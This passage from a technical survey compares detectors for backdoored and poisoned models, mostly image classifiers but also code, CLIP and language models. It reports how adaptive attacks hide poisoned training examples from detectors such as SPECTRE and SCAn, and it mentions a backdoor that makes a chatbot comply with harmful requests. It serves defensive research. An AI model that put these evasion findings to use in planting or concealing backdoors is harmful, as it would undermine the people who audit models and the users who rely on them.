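SCALE-UP can run without any clean images. A second version uses 100 clean images per class to correct for classes whose predictions are naturally stable, but this raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933. The five extra predictions slowed the system by about 5% when the hardware processed them together with the original, but a service that charges per query would still charge for all six.

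The weak point is the cap on brightness. Brightening leaves black and white pixels unchanged, so a clean image made mostly of these hardly changes and keeps its label. It can also turn the area around a white trigger white, so that the trigger disappears.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured SCALE-UP's false alarms on CIFAR-10 under eight attacks. SCALE-UP flagged between 19% and 29% of clean images from ordinary classes and between 54% and 94% of those from the target class. In the road-sign example, a filter like this would reject most real speed-limit signs.

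### IBD-PSC: amplifying the model

Hou and colleagues scale the model's parameters instead, which have no upper limit. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise each activation a and then apply a learned scale γ and shift β:

b = γ(a − μ)/σ + β.

IBD-PSC makes five modified copies of the model. In the first, it multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last k batch normalization layers, and each later copy has one more amplified layer. To choose k, the defender amplifies one layer after another until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images.

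If y′ is the label that the original model gives to the input x, the score is the average probability that the five amplified models give to y′:

PSC(x) = (1/5) Σⱼ Fⱼ(x)_y′.

The detector flags inputs that score above 0.9. If the amplified models assign the "speed limit" label to a stickered sign with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.95, the score is their average, 0.97. A clean sign with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.42.

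Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem that large enough activations push every input towards the target class. The model already assigns triggered inputs to that class, so their labels stay the same. It also assigns clean target-class images, such as speed-limit signs, to that class, so the theorem implies a false alarm for every one of them. In the experiments, however, amplification usually moved those images to another class that was hard for the model to classify, such as cats. Hou and colleagues did not expect this and leave the explanation to future work.

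IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean target-class images under a fixed-patch attack, but 69.2% under WaNet. For the other classes, its false positive rate was between 0.6% and 10.1%, much lower than SCALE-UP's.

The defender needs full access to the weights and some clean images. The experiments used 100, though 25 could be enough. The five amplified models take about five times the memory, or about five times as long if the defender runs them one after another. Networks without batch normalisation, which include most transformers, would need a different version of the method.

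### Side-by-side tests

Hou and colleagues compared their detector with STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo. TeCo applies noise, blur and other kinds of damage to the input and checks whether the prediction tolerates some kinds much better than others. These are the detectors' AUROC scores for five attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
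| Faint pattern over the whole image | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| Invisible, differs by image (ISSBA) | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Dynamic | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.983 |

IBD-PSC has the best score in every row, but its developers ran the test, and some of the other scores conflict with earlier results. SCALE-UP scores 0.672 on WaNet here, but its developers reported 0.918. Hou and colleagues used a harder variant of WaNet in at least one of their comparisons, which may explain the difference. STRIP's scores on the dynamic attack also conflict. Its F1 score is 28.3% in Ma and colleagues' experiments and 90.7% in Hou and colleagues', although both papers cite the same attack and test it on CIFAR-10. Neither paper gives enough detail to explain this, so a single published score for STRIP is weak evidence of how it would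 perform elsewhere.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that STRIP was the second most popular baseline. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the papers almost never reported running time or memory use. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the setup.

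*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBD-PSC struggles with source-specific triggers. The paper's detector, also called TED++, follows an input through all the layers of the network. A stickered stop sign should resemble other stop signs in the early layers and speed-limit signs only in the later ones. At each layer, TED++ ranks how close the input is to clean examples of the predicted class, and gives it the worst rank if it lies further away than clean examples normally do. It flags inputs with an unusual sequence of ranks. Le and colleagues report near-perfect detection with five clean images per class, while the older method TED had an AUROC below 0.7 with fewer than 100 clean images in total.

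Some of these methods transfer poorly to other tasks. *STEP* (2026) compared them on a speech model under seven attacks. STRIP was almost perfect when the trigger was a sound added to any recording, with an AUROC of at least 99.9% for two such triggers. SCALE-UP was at chance for all seven attacks. Scaling makes an image brighter, but speech systems often adjust each recording to a standard volume, which would cancel the scaling. TeCo's AUROC was below 25% on six attacks, so clean recordings looked more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its score would have helped on those six but failed on the seventh, where its AUROC was 85%.

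*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found that adapted versions of STRIP and TeCo were ineffective for models that label every pixel of an image. Researchers have also built run-time detectors for text-to-image models, as in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), and for image encoders such as CLIP. One detector for image encoders, *BackdoorIDS* (2026), increased running time by about a third in one setting.

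*IDEA* (2026) tested detectors on AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. For each agent, the defender ranked the scores of 1,000 clean steps and set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%. This avoids STRIP's assumption that the scores are normally distributed. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps triggered by a patch, but at most 16.9% for any other type of trigger. Its measured false positive rate was 1.1%, or 11 steps in 1,000, and the difference from the 1% target could be due to chance.

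SCALE-UP never raised an alarm. With five copies of each input, its score can take only six values, and the defender must flag either every input with the highest score or none. If more than 1% of clean inputs get that score, no useful threshold meets the 1% false-alarm target. An AUROC does not show this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far more false alarms than a defender would accept.

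All the detectors described so far can only reject a flagged input, but a car still has to respond to the sign in front of it. The system in *Beyond Small Patches* tries to repair the image instead. It divides the image into regions, paints over the smaller ones one at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. It then paints over all the regions that changed the prediction and runs the model again. This reduced the attack success rate to 1.16% in the best case, but the system has to repaint each region it tests and run the model each time.

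### Running the same tests over a training set

STRIP, Beatrix, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC can also score training examples if the defender first trains a model on the suspect data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures are harder to use on inputs to a running model because they need a whole group of examples.

Hou and colleagues used IBD-PSC to look for poisoned images in CIFAR-10 training sets, and it found all of them in three attacks. Their table shows false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.1%, which is thousands of clean images, although they describe the rate as close to 0%. After they deleted the flagged images and retrained, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs reached the target class, but clean accuracy was between 86.0% and 89.3%, compared with 94.4% for a model trained on clean data. MSPC, a method related to SCALE-UP but designed for training sets, found at least 99% of the poisoned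 images in two of the attacks but only 55.1% in the WaNet attack, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%.

Unlike in run-time use, the model has already learned the images being checked. It may be unusually confident about clean training images, so its predictions for them could stay the same after blending or scaling. Hou and colleagues attribute IBD-PSC's higher false positive rate on traffic signs, about 6% even with clean models, to this kind of overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed patch, the rate rose from under 2% on test images to 6.6% on training images, which fits the explanation, but it did not rise under WaNet.

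Mistakes also matter more at run time, when each triggered input that the detector misses is a successful attack and each false alarm denies someone a prediction. In a training set, a few missed examples may be too few to plant the backdoor, and losing some clean ones usually does little harm. The defender also has more time to check a training set, so slow methods that need a hundred blends per image are practical.

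Most usefully, the defender can combine scores, as Beatrix does in its offline mode. This mode divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and tests whether their activations follow the same distribution. It reports a class as a target if the difference is much larger than in other classes, using the same cut-off of e² as SCAn. Under dynamic attacks on the traffic signs, it identified target classes with an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for SCAn and 11.1% for activation clustering. Unlike activation clustering, Beatrix still needs trusted images for this.

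A defender can also combine the scores of individual inputs to judge whether a whole model is backdoored. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) did this with SCALE-UP, but chose the threshold that worked best on the models under test, which a real defender could not do.

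## Poisoned examples that do not separate from clean ones

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn all assume latent separability, meaning a gap between clean and poisoned examples in the model's latent representations. SPECTRE and SCAn can detect a narrower gap than the older methods, but they still require one. Whether a gap always exists depends on what causes it.

### Why poisoned examples usually separate

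Qi and colleagues discuss two explanations, which they regard as complementary. One, which goes back to Tran and colleagues, is that the trigger produces a dominating signal. A stickered stop sign still has a red octagon and the word "stop". For a network to label it "speed limit", the sticker must outweigh those features, so it has to change the network's internal representation a great deal. Only the poisoned images have stickers, so their representations end up far from those of the rest of their class.

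The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule. It can classify every poisoned image as a speed-limit sign from the yellow square alone, whereas it recognises real speed-limit signs by their digits and shape. The two tasks share only a label, and nothing in training pushes the network to represent their examples alike.

If a dominating signal causes the gap between poisoned and clean examples, the gap should shrink when the network learns the trigger only weakly, and widen as poisoned examples become more common. If a shortcut causes it, the gap should shrink when the trigger alone does not determine the label, because the network then has to use the rest of the image too. Source-specific backdoors meet this condition, and Tang and colleagues found that their poisoned images did mix with clean ones.

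### Two attacks that four detectors missed

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks to test whether an attacker who can poison the data but not control the training could remove the separation between poisoned and clean examples. They call the attacks adaptive because the attacker prepares the poison with the detectors in mind. Adaptive-Blend uses a faint pattern over the whole image as its trigger, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches.

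Qi and colleagues compared these with six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. Every attack put 150 poisoned images in the target class, about 3% of that class and 0.3% of the training set. The network was a small ResNet whose feature vectors have only 64 numbers. The table gives the share of the poison that each detector removed, averaged over three runs. The silhouette score measures the separation directly, because they computed it from the true split between clean and poisoned images.

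| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 0.47 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.26 |
| Invisible, differs by image (ISSBA) | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 0.39 |
| Dynamic | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 0.44 |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 0.40 |
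| Source-specific | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.29 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.09 |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned examples in every ordinary attack and almost none in the adaptive ones. After retraining on the examples the detectors left, the model still assigned at least 62% of triggered inputs to the target class under Adaptive-Blend and at least 93% under Adaptive-Patch. Random flips and crops of the training images can change a detector's results. Qi and colleagues ran each detector with and without them and reported the better outcome, which favoured the detectors.

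Activation clustering also did badly on ordinary attacks, but probably for a different reason. Three of its figures are close to one third, which suggests that it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two. With 300 poisoned images instead of 150, it found 100% of the clean-label poison, 95.7% of the dynamic poison and 85.3% of the faint-pattern poison, but still none of ISSBA's. In most of these attacks, there was a gap between the poisoned and clean examples, but 2-means needed more poison to find it.

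### How far the result reaches

The adaptive attacks reduced the separation between poisoned and clean examples but did not eliminate it. The spectral signatures defence removed 10% to 13% of the adaptive poison and 4.5% of the clean images, so it still did two or three times better than chance. Qi and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the true clean and poisoned labels to find the best flat boundary between the two groups of feature vectors. The groups lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but they still differed. A defender would have to find the boundary without those labels.

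The gap also returned when Qi and colleagues increased the number of poisoned images from 50 to 1,000, and at the upper end the detectors began to find the adaptive poison again. They reason that a pattern repeated in enough images becomes useful enough that the network comes to rely on it. The dominating-signal explanation predicts this result, which means that the attacks only work within a limited range of poisoning rates. Hiding the poison also weakened one of the attacks, Adaptive-Blend, which succeeded on 76.5% of triggered inputs, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version.

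Detection also depends on the network. When Qi and colleagues switched to VGG-16, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, while SPECTRE, normally the stronger method, removed none of either. SPECTRE deletes images from only one class, and it had probably picked the wrong one. Something similar may have happened on the German traffic signs, where it found nothing in three of four ordinary attacks. Some failures that look like missing separation may therefore be failures to identify the target class.

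An attack whose poisoned examples go undetected in the training set can still be detected when the model is in use. With its false positive rate set to 10%, STRIP caught 99.9% of Adaptive-Patch's triggered inputs, but only 7.4% of Adaptive-Blend's.

### Poison that contains no trigger

An attacker can also keep the trigger out of the training data and add it only to inputs given to the finished model. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) built poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class and have the correct label. They tested two-class models on ImageNet photographs of the source class with the trigger patch added. Models trained on clean data classified 98.7% of these correctly, compared with only 43.7% for models trained on the poisoned data.

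They then ran spectral signatures with the target class specified. The class held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the method deleted the 135 with the highest scores. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the deleted images was poisoned. In the other two, 8 and 55 were. Deleting 135 images at random would have removed about 15 poisoned ones, so in most pairs the poisoned images must have lain near the middle along the direction v, as they did when Hayase and colleagues labelled 125 trucks "deer".

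This may not be a failure of separability in general. In most of their experiments, Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an already trained network. The earlier layers, which produce the features, were not trained on the poison and so could not learn to amplify it. Spectral signatures was also the only detector they tried, and SPECTRE has since found clean-label poison that spectral signatures missed.

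### The gap may lie in another layer

Most detectors examine one layer near the end of the network. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue that no single layer is right for every attack. They looked at two kinds of attack with more than one target class. "All-to-all" attacks relabel poisoned images from each class as the next class, and "untargeted" attacks give every poisoned image a random label. In plots of an all-to-all attack with a patch trigger, the clean and poisoned images formed separate groups in the early and middle layers but mixed in the deeper ones. With a warping trigger, they mixed in most layers.

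Activation clustering, which uses only activations from the last hidden layer, detected at most 0.7% of the poisoned images in any of 14 such attacks on CIFAR-10, although a tenth of the training set was poisoned. It also flagged about 10% of the clean images, so picking the same number of images at random would have caught more of the poisoned ones.

The paper's own detector, FLARE, uses activations from all the layers. It puts them on a common scale, takes the most unusual value from each channel and joins these values into one vector per image. It then splits the whole training set into two clusters by density, dropping the last few layers if the clean images would otherwise split by class. FLARE labels as poison the cluster that stays intact better as the density threshold rises, because poisoned images share a trigger and should be packed more tightly. It needs no clean reference set.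 It found at least 95% of the poisoned images in 13 of the 14 attacks and 80.5% in the other, with false positive rates below 0.3%.

Hou and colleagues also report that FLARE found 92.1% of the poisoned examples in Adaptive-Patch. But they poisoned 10% of the training set, more than 30 times the share that Qi and colleagues used, and poisoned examples start to separate from clean ones again at a share far below 10%. We therefore can't tell from this result whether FLARE would find 150 poisoned images.

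### SCR: subtracting what clean examples can explain

*SCR* (semantic counterfactual residualization), from November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to recover a hidden gap between poisoned and clean examples. Like SCAn, it tries to remove ordinary variation before looking for poison, but it estimates that variation separately for each image instead of assuming that all classes vary alike.

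The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records feature vectors for the training images and for a clean reference set, by default 30 images per class. For each training image with feature vector h, SCR looks for the mixture of same-class reference vectors h₁, h₂, … that comes closest to it. It chooses weights α₁, α₂, … that minimise

‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ²,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The term with λ discourages SCR from putting all the weight on one reference. The mixture is an estimate of what the image would look like to the network if it were clean, and the residual r is whatever is left over when SCR subtracts it from h.

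Suppose again that one neuron responds to brightness and another to yellow squares, and that the defender has two clean speed-limit signs, a dark one at (2, 0) and a bright one at (8, 0). Ignoring λ, these are the results for three images labelled "speed limit":

| Image | Feature vector | Best mixture | Residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
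| Stickered stop sign | (5, 6) | (5, 0) | (0, 6) | 6 |
| Electronic speed-limit sign | (12, 0) | (8, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 |

The differences in brightness between ordinary signs have disappeared, because a mixture of a dark sign and a bright one can match any brightness in between. The electronic sign is brighter than either reference, so it keeps a large residual even though it is clean. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images in the class share, rather than just flagging large residuals.

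To find one, SCR models the residuals of each class as a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds with the same fixed spread. The cloud for images that the references explain is centred on zero, and the other is centred on an unknown shift u. An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates u and the share of images in the shifted cloud. In the example, u would point along the yellow axis if there were enough stickered signs.

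SCR then screens the classes. With d numbers in a feature vector, it computes the strength of each class's shift, U = ‖u‖/√d, and standardises it:

Z = (U − median of U over all classes) / MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation. Only classes with Z above 10 go on to the last step, and SCR keeps every image in the others.

In a class that fails the screen, each image's score is the length of its residual along u. The stickered sign scores 6, the ordinary sign 1 and the electronic sign 0. To set the threshold, SCR reconstructs each clean reference from the others, scores its residual, and computes the mean and standard deviation of these scores. With 30 references and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the mean plus about 2.5 standard deviations. If the references' scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the threshold is 2.2, and SCR flags only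 the stickered sign.

The defender does not have to guess how much poison there is or which class it targets. But the screen, like SCAn's comparison of classes, needs several classes, most of them clean, so SCR could not find poison in a two-class dataset such as Tamang's chest X-rays. The paper considers only attacks with a single target class and leaves attacks with several to future work.

### SCR against eight other detectors

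The developers tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of the same attacks on each of two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They left three clean-label attacks out of the tests on the harder datasets because these attacks succeeded on too few triggered inputs. Each result is an average over ten runs. The table gives the average true positive rate, with the false positive rate in brackets.

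| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% (2.0%) | 99.9% (0.4%) | 99.8% (0.2%) |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% (3.1%) | 65.6% (0.6%) | 66.1% (0.3%) |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% (5.0%) | 68.8% (5.1%) | 77.8% (5.0%) |
| Beatrix | 81.2% (3.9%) | 37.4% (3.7%) | 53.7% (10.6%) |
| Confusion training | 80.3% (2.8%) | 62.0% (1.3%) | 87.0% (1.2%) |
| PSBD | 74.1% (19.9%) | 54.8% (2.5%) | 53.0% (4.1%) |
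| AGPD | 71.2% (4.1%) | 43.3% (0.2%) | 63.9% (15.8%) |
| FLARE | 41.3% (10.3%) | 52.7% (1.1%) | 33.3% (0.3%) |
| SCAn | 40.0% (0.0%) | 65.9% (0.0%) | 65.7% (0.0%) |

SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a network trained in a way that strengthens backdoor activations. PSBD checks how predictions change when some neurons are switched off at random. On each dataset, every detector except SCR missed more than a fifth of the poison in at least one attack. SCR found at least 98% in every attack, including 98.6% for Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the whole training set poisoned. The twelve attacks do not include Adaptive-Patch, which SPECTRE missed completely in the tests by Qi and colleagues. On unpoisoned data, SCR flagged no class and deleted nothing.

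SCR finds the target class and nearly all the poison in it, but the overall false positive rates understate how many of that class's clean images it deletes. It deletes images only from classes that fail the screen. If only the target class fails, the 0.43% rate on CIFAR-100 means deleting about 210 of that class's 500 clean images. The same calculation gives about 230 of 500 for Tiny ImageNet and about a fifth of the class for CIFAR-10. All three would be far above the nominal 1%.

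The damage after retraining was fairly small. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a model trained on the original clean data, and the average attack success rate fell below 1%. Accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than after deleting exactly the poisoned examples, but at most 0.7 points lower than that of the model trained on clean data.

In an ablation study, SCR without class screening found just as much poison, but its false positive rate rose from at most 2.0% to 47.1% on CIFAR-10, 56.2% on CIFAR-100 and 63.0% on Tiny ImageNet. This happens because SCR chooses the direction u to fit the training images. Even in a clean class, it will find some direction along which many of them stand out, particularly when a feature vector has more numbers than the class has images. The references were not used to choose that direction, so they score lower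 on it and the threshold is too low. This presumably also explains the false alarms in the target class.

The other parts of SCR matter as well. With the average of the class's references in place of the individual mixtures, SCR found 90.5% of the poison on CIFAR-10 but only 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. With only the single nearest reference, it found 18.1% on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets. Scoring images by the length of the residual instead of its component along u gave 70.2%, 16.0% and 25.5% on the three datasets, which is the problem of the electronic sign. Results also got worse with fewer than 30 references per class. That number is modest for ten classes, but for Tiny ImageNet someone has to verify 6,000 images.

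Some of the other detectors' scores are hard to interpret because *SCR* gives most poisoning rates as shares of the whole training set. In datasets with many small classes, these are much larger shares of the target class. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-100 adds 500 poisoned images to a class with 500 clean ones, so half the class is poisoned. Poisoning 1% of Tiny ImageNet adds 1,000 to a class with 500 clean ones, so two thirds of the class is poisoned.

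SPECTRE assumes that poisoned images are the minority. Under the patch attack on Tiny ImageNet, it removed 508 of the 1,000 poisoned images and 0.50% of the clean ones, about 495 images, which is nearly every clean image in the class. It had separated the two groups but treated the clean images as the outliers. Its low average on this dataset is therefore weak evidence about whether the poison was separable. Its 3.1% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 may also be wrong. That rate comes almost entirely from one attack, listed at 32.90%, but in the other settings SPECTRE deleted as many images as there were poisoned ones. If it did the same for this attack, the rate would be 3.29%.

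Some results also conflict with earlier tests. SCAn failed to identify the target class of a plain patch attack on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, although Qi and colleagues found that it caught 99.1% of the poisoned images when there were 150. FLARE caught 0.9% of the images poisoned with an invisible trigger and flagged half of the clean ones, probably because it picked the wrong cluster. Its developers had reported nearly perfect detection of the same kind of trigger at twice the poisoning rate. SCR's lead is so large that these doubts are unlikely to change its first place, but the rankings of the other eight detectors are much less certain.

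### Gradients instead of activations

A network may arrive at similar activations for clean and poisoned images in different ways. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, use this idea in a detector called AGPD. For each training image, AGPD computes the gradient of the score for the image's label with respect to a layer's activations. This gradient shows which changes in the activations would raise that score. A stickered stop sign and a real speed-limit sign are very different images, so Yuan and colleagues expect the two gradients to point in different directions.

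AGPD measures the angle between each image's gradient and that of one clean image from the same class. A class whose gradients spread unusually widely compared with other classes is a target class. Within it, AGPD finds the image whose gradient is furthest from the clean reference's, and gives every other image the score

s = (1 − cos θ_far) / [(1 − cos θ_far) + (1 − cos θ_ref)],

where θ_far is the angle to the furthest gradient and θ_ref the angle to the reference. If the two cosines are 0.97 and 0, the score is 0.03/1.03, or about 0.03. AGPD removes images that score below 0.05 and repeats the procedure until the scores settle down.

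In the SCR paper's own comparison, AGPD caught 97.0% of the Adaptive-Blend poison on CIFAR-10 and flagged 0.17% of the clean images, while SCR caught 98.6% and flagged 3.57%. AGPD may be the better choice for that attack. But it found none of the poison in three of the four clean-label attacks, which fits its rationale, since clean-label poison starts out as images of the target class. It also flagged about a third of all clean images in four of the nine attacks on Tiny ImageNet.

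### Watching the training

Two other detectors look for poison in how the network learns. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Telltale, which records each image's loss, a measure of the network's error on it, after every pass through the training data. Telltale discards the passes before training settles down, compresses the rest of the loss curve and applies a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the curve fluctuates at different speeds. A density-based clustering algorithm then picks out the poisoned images. Telltale needs no clean images, and it also works on tasks without classes because every kind of training has a loss. It found all the poisoned images in the training data of a model that estimates people's ages from photographs.

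Confusion training comes from the same research group as the adaptive attacks. The defender gives clean images random labels, adds them to the suspect data and trains a network on the mixture. Gao and colleagues say the random labels prevent the network from learning what the classes normally look like, but it can still learn a trigger. So if the network predicts the label a suspect image was given, that image is likely to be poisoned.

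Gao and colleagues tested Telltale and confusion training on Adaptive-Blend with 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the same share as Qi and colleagues, but on a larger network. Telltale found 95.3% of the poison with a false positive rate of 2.0%, and confusion training found 93.5% with a rate of 4.9%. Since only about 150 images were poisoned, Telltale would have flagged nearly 1,000 clean images to find 143 poisoned ones. That many false positives is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, and the results are strong evidence that other methods can detect poison that SPECTRE misses.

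Confusion training is less dependable than this suggests. In the comparison by SCR's developers, it found 98.6% of the Adaptive-Blend poison on CIFAR-100 and 85.0% on Tiny ImageNet, but none on CIFAR-10. That CIFAR-10 test used more than three times as much poison as Gao and colleagues' test. Neither paper explains the difference in results. Confusion training also found only 12% of the 25 images poisoned by Narcissus, a clean-label attack, while Telltale found 24 of them.

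### Why SPECTRE's results differ

SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the Adaptive-Blend poisoned examples in one paper and 83.4% in the other. Both tests used CIFAR-10 but differed in several other ways.

| | Qi and colleagues | *SCR* |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images in the target class | 150 | 500 |
| Share of the whole training set | 0.3% | 1% |
| Share of the target class (ε) | about 3% | about 9% |
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
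| Number of poisoned images | given to SPECTRE | given to SPECTRE |
| Target class | chosen by SPECTRE | given to SPECTRE |
| Images deleted | 225 | about 500 |
| Poison removed | 6.9% | 83.4% |

More poison widens the gap, as Qi and colleagues found, and gives SPECTRE more examples from which to estimate the poison's direction. The network in the second test is much larger and may represent the images differently. Knowing the target class could matter as much as either of these differences. If SPECTRE picks the wrong class, it removes none of the poison, even if it could have separated poisoned from clean examples in the right one. The VGG-16 results suggest that this happens under adaptive attacks.

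Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we cannot say how much each contributes. The number of deleted images does not explain the difference, because Qi and colleagues let SPECTRE delete 1.5 times the number of poisoned images, more than the second test allowed. A real defender would know neither the target class nor the amount of poison, so 83.4% is best read as SPECTRE's performance when it is given that information.

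## Code, image-text and language models

Most of the detectors described so far are designed for models that sort inputs into classes. In that setting, labels divide the training set into groups, each image has one feature vector per layer, and the attacker wants the model to output one particular label. Tasks such as summarising code, matching images with captions and holding conversations lack some or all of these properties, so defenders have had to adapt or replace the classic methods.

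Without classes, the defender has to search the whole training set, which makes poison harder to detect. The 250 poisoned images used by Tran and colleagues would then make up 0.5% of the data searched (ε) instead of 5%.

Language models also produce many feature vectors for each example, because they split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute separate activations for each. A document of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 feature vectors in every layer. A defender could average them, but if a trigger changed only two of the vectors, each by the same amount, the average would change by only 1/500 of that amount. The last token's vector may work better, because the network computes it from all the tokens before it.

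An attacker can also aim to make a model produce a certain kind of text. For example, a backdoor might make a chatbot comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The chatbot's replies then depend on the request, so they share no label or phrase that a detector could look for.

### Spectral signatures on code

Since *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, researchers who apply spectral signatures to code have usually scored examples along the top ten singular vectors and deleted 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested whether other settings work better for models that summarise Python functions. The poisoned functions contained harmless extra code or renamed variables, and the attacker wanted the model to summarise them as "This function is load from the disk safely."

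The study used three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is the same in every function, a grammatical trigger is random code generated from a set of rules, and an adaptive trigger depends on the function around it. Each was used with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set poisoned, making nine attacks. Without a defence, all nine succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs.

The study tried 28 settings against each attack, varying the number of singular vectors (from 1 to 50), the code model that supplied the features (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of the data deleted (10% or 15%). The table gives attack success rates after retraining.

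| Trigger | Poisoned share of training set | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The study reports an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points, but this covers only the six attacks for which it counts the usual setting as suboptimal. Over all nine, the average is about 28 points. Some of the gain may come from deleting more data. At 5% poisoning, the usual rule deletes 7.5% of the examples, while the alternatives delete 10% or 15%. In practice, a defender could not choose the best setting by measuring attack success, because that requires the trigger.

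The clearest pattern was that using more singular vectors improved the defence at 1% poisoning, where the average attack success rate was 10.8% with ten or more vectors and 97.8% with three or fewer. This fits the covariance formula, in which a small ε gives the poison little variance, so the poison's direction may rank well below the first few singular vectors. At 5% and 10%, using fewer vectors gave slightly lower attack success rates, but the differences were within the margins of error. CodeBERT's features worked better against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against adaptive ones.

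The study also looked for a way to predict, with little computation, whether a backdoor would survive retraining. The share of poison removed had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. But at a fixed poisoning rate, the two measures should rank the settings almost identically, so the reported correlations of −0.05 and 0.57 at 5% poisoning are odd. A defender also cannot calculate either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

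A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model for code, with 1% poisoning. Using 50 singular vectors instead of 10 halved the attack's success rate for adaptive triggers, from 25% to 12.5%, and for grammatical ones, from 100% to 50%. These round numbers suggest that the test had very few triggered inputs. With the fixed trigger, the attack still succeeded every time, even though fewer than one in a thousand of the remaining examples was poisoned.

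### Poisoned captions and triggered images

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a feature vector, another does the same for text, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify a photo of a road sign, CLIP compares the photo's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a stop sign" and picks the closest. An attacker can poison the training data by pairing images of stop signs that have stickers on them with captions about speed limits.

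The captions are free text, so the defender cannot sort the pairs into classes. But they can still ask whether an example lies in an unusually empty part of feature space compared with its neighbours. Let d(x) be the distance from example x to its k-th nearest neighbour. A simple local outlier score is the average of

d(x) / d(y)

over the k nearest neighbours y of x. If d(x) is 0.6 and each neighbour has a distance of 0.2, the score is 3. A score near 1 is normal, whether the examples in that region are crowded or sparse.

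Researchers have found that poisoned image-text pairs tend to have much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones, so scores that measure this sparsity can identify them. They also found an apparently unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions 3M, a public dataset of about three million captioned web images, and a publicly available CLIP-style model had learned it. Searching for poison can therefore reveal accidental associations in web data, and a flagged group of examples is not by itself evidence of an attack.

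Someone who downloads a trained CLIP model has to check images for triggers as they arrive. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* finds that a triggered image's match with a class description changes little when the description changes, and uses this to detect such images.

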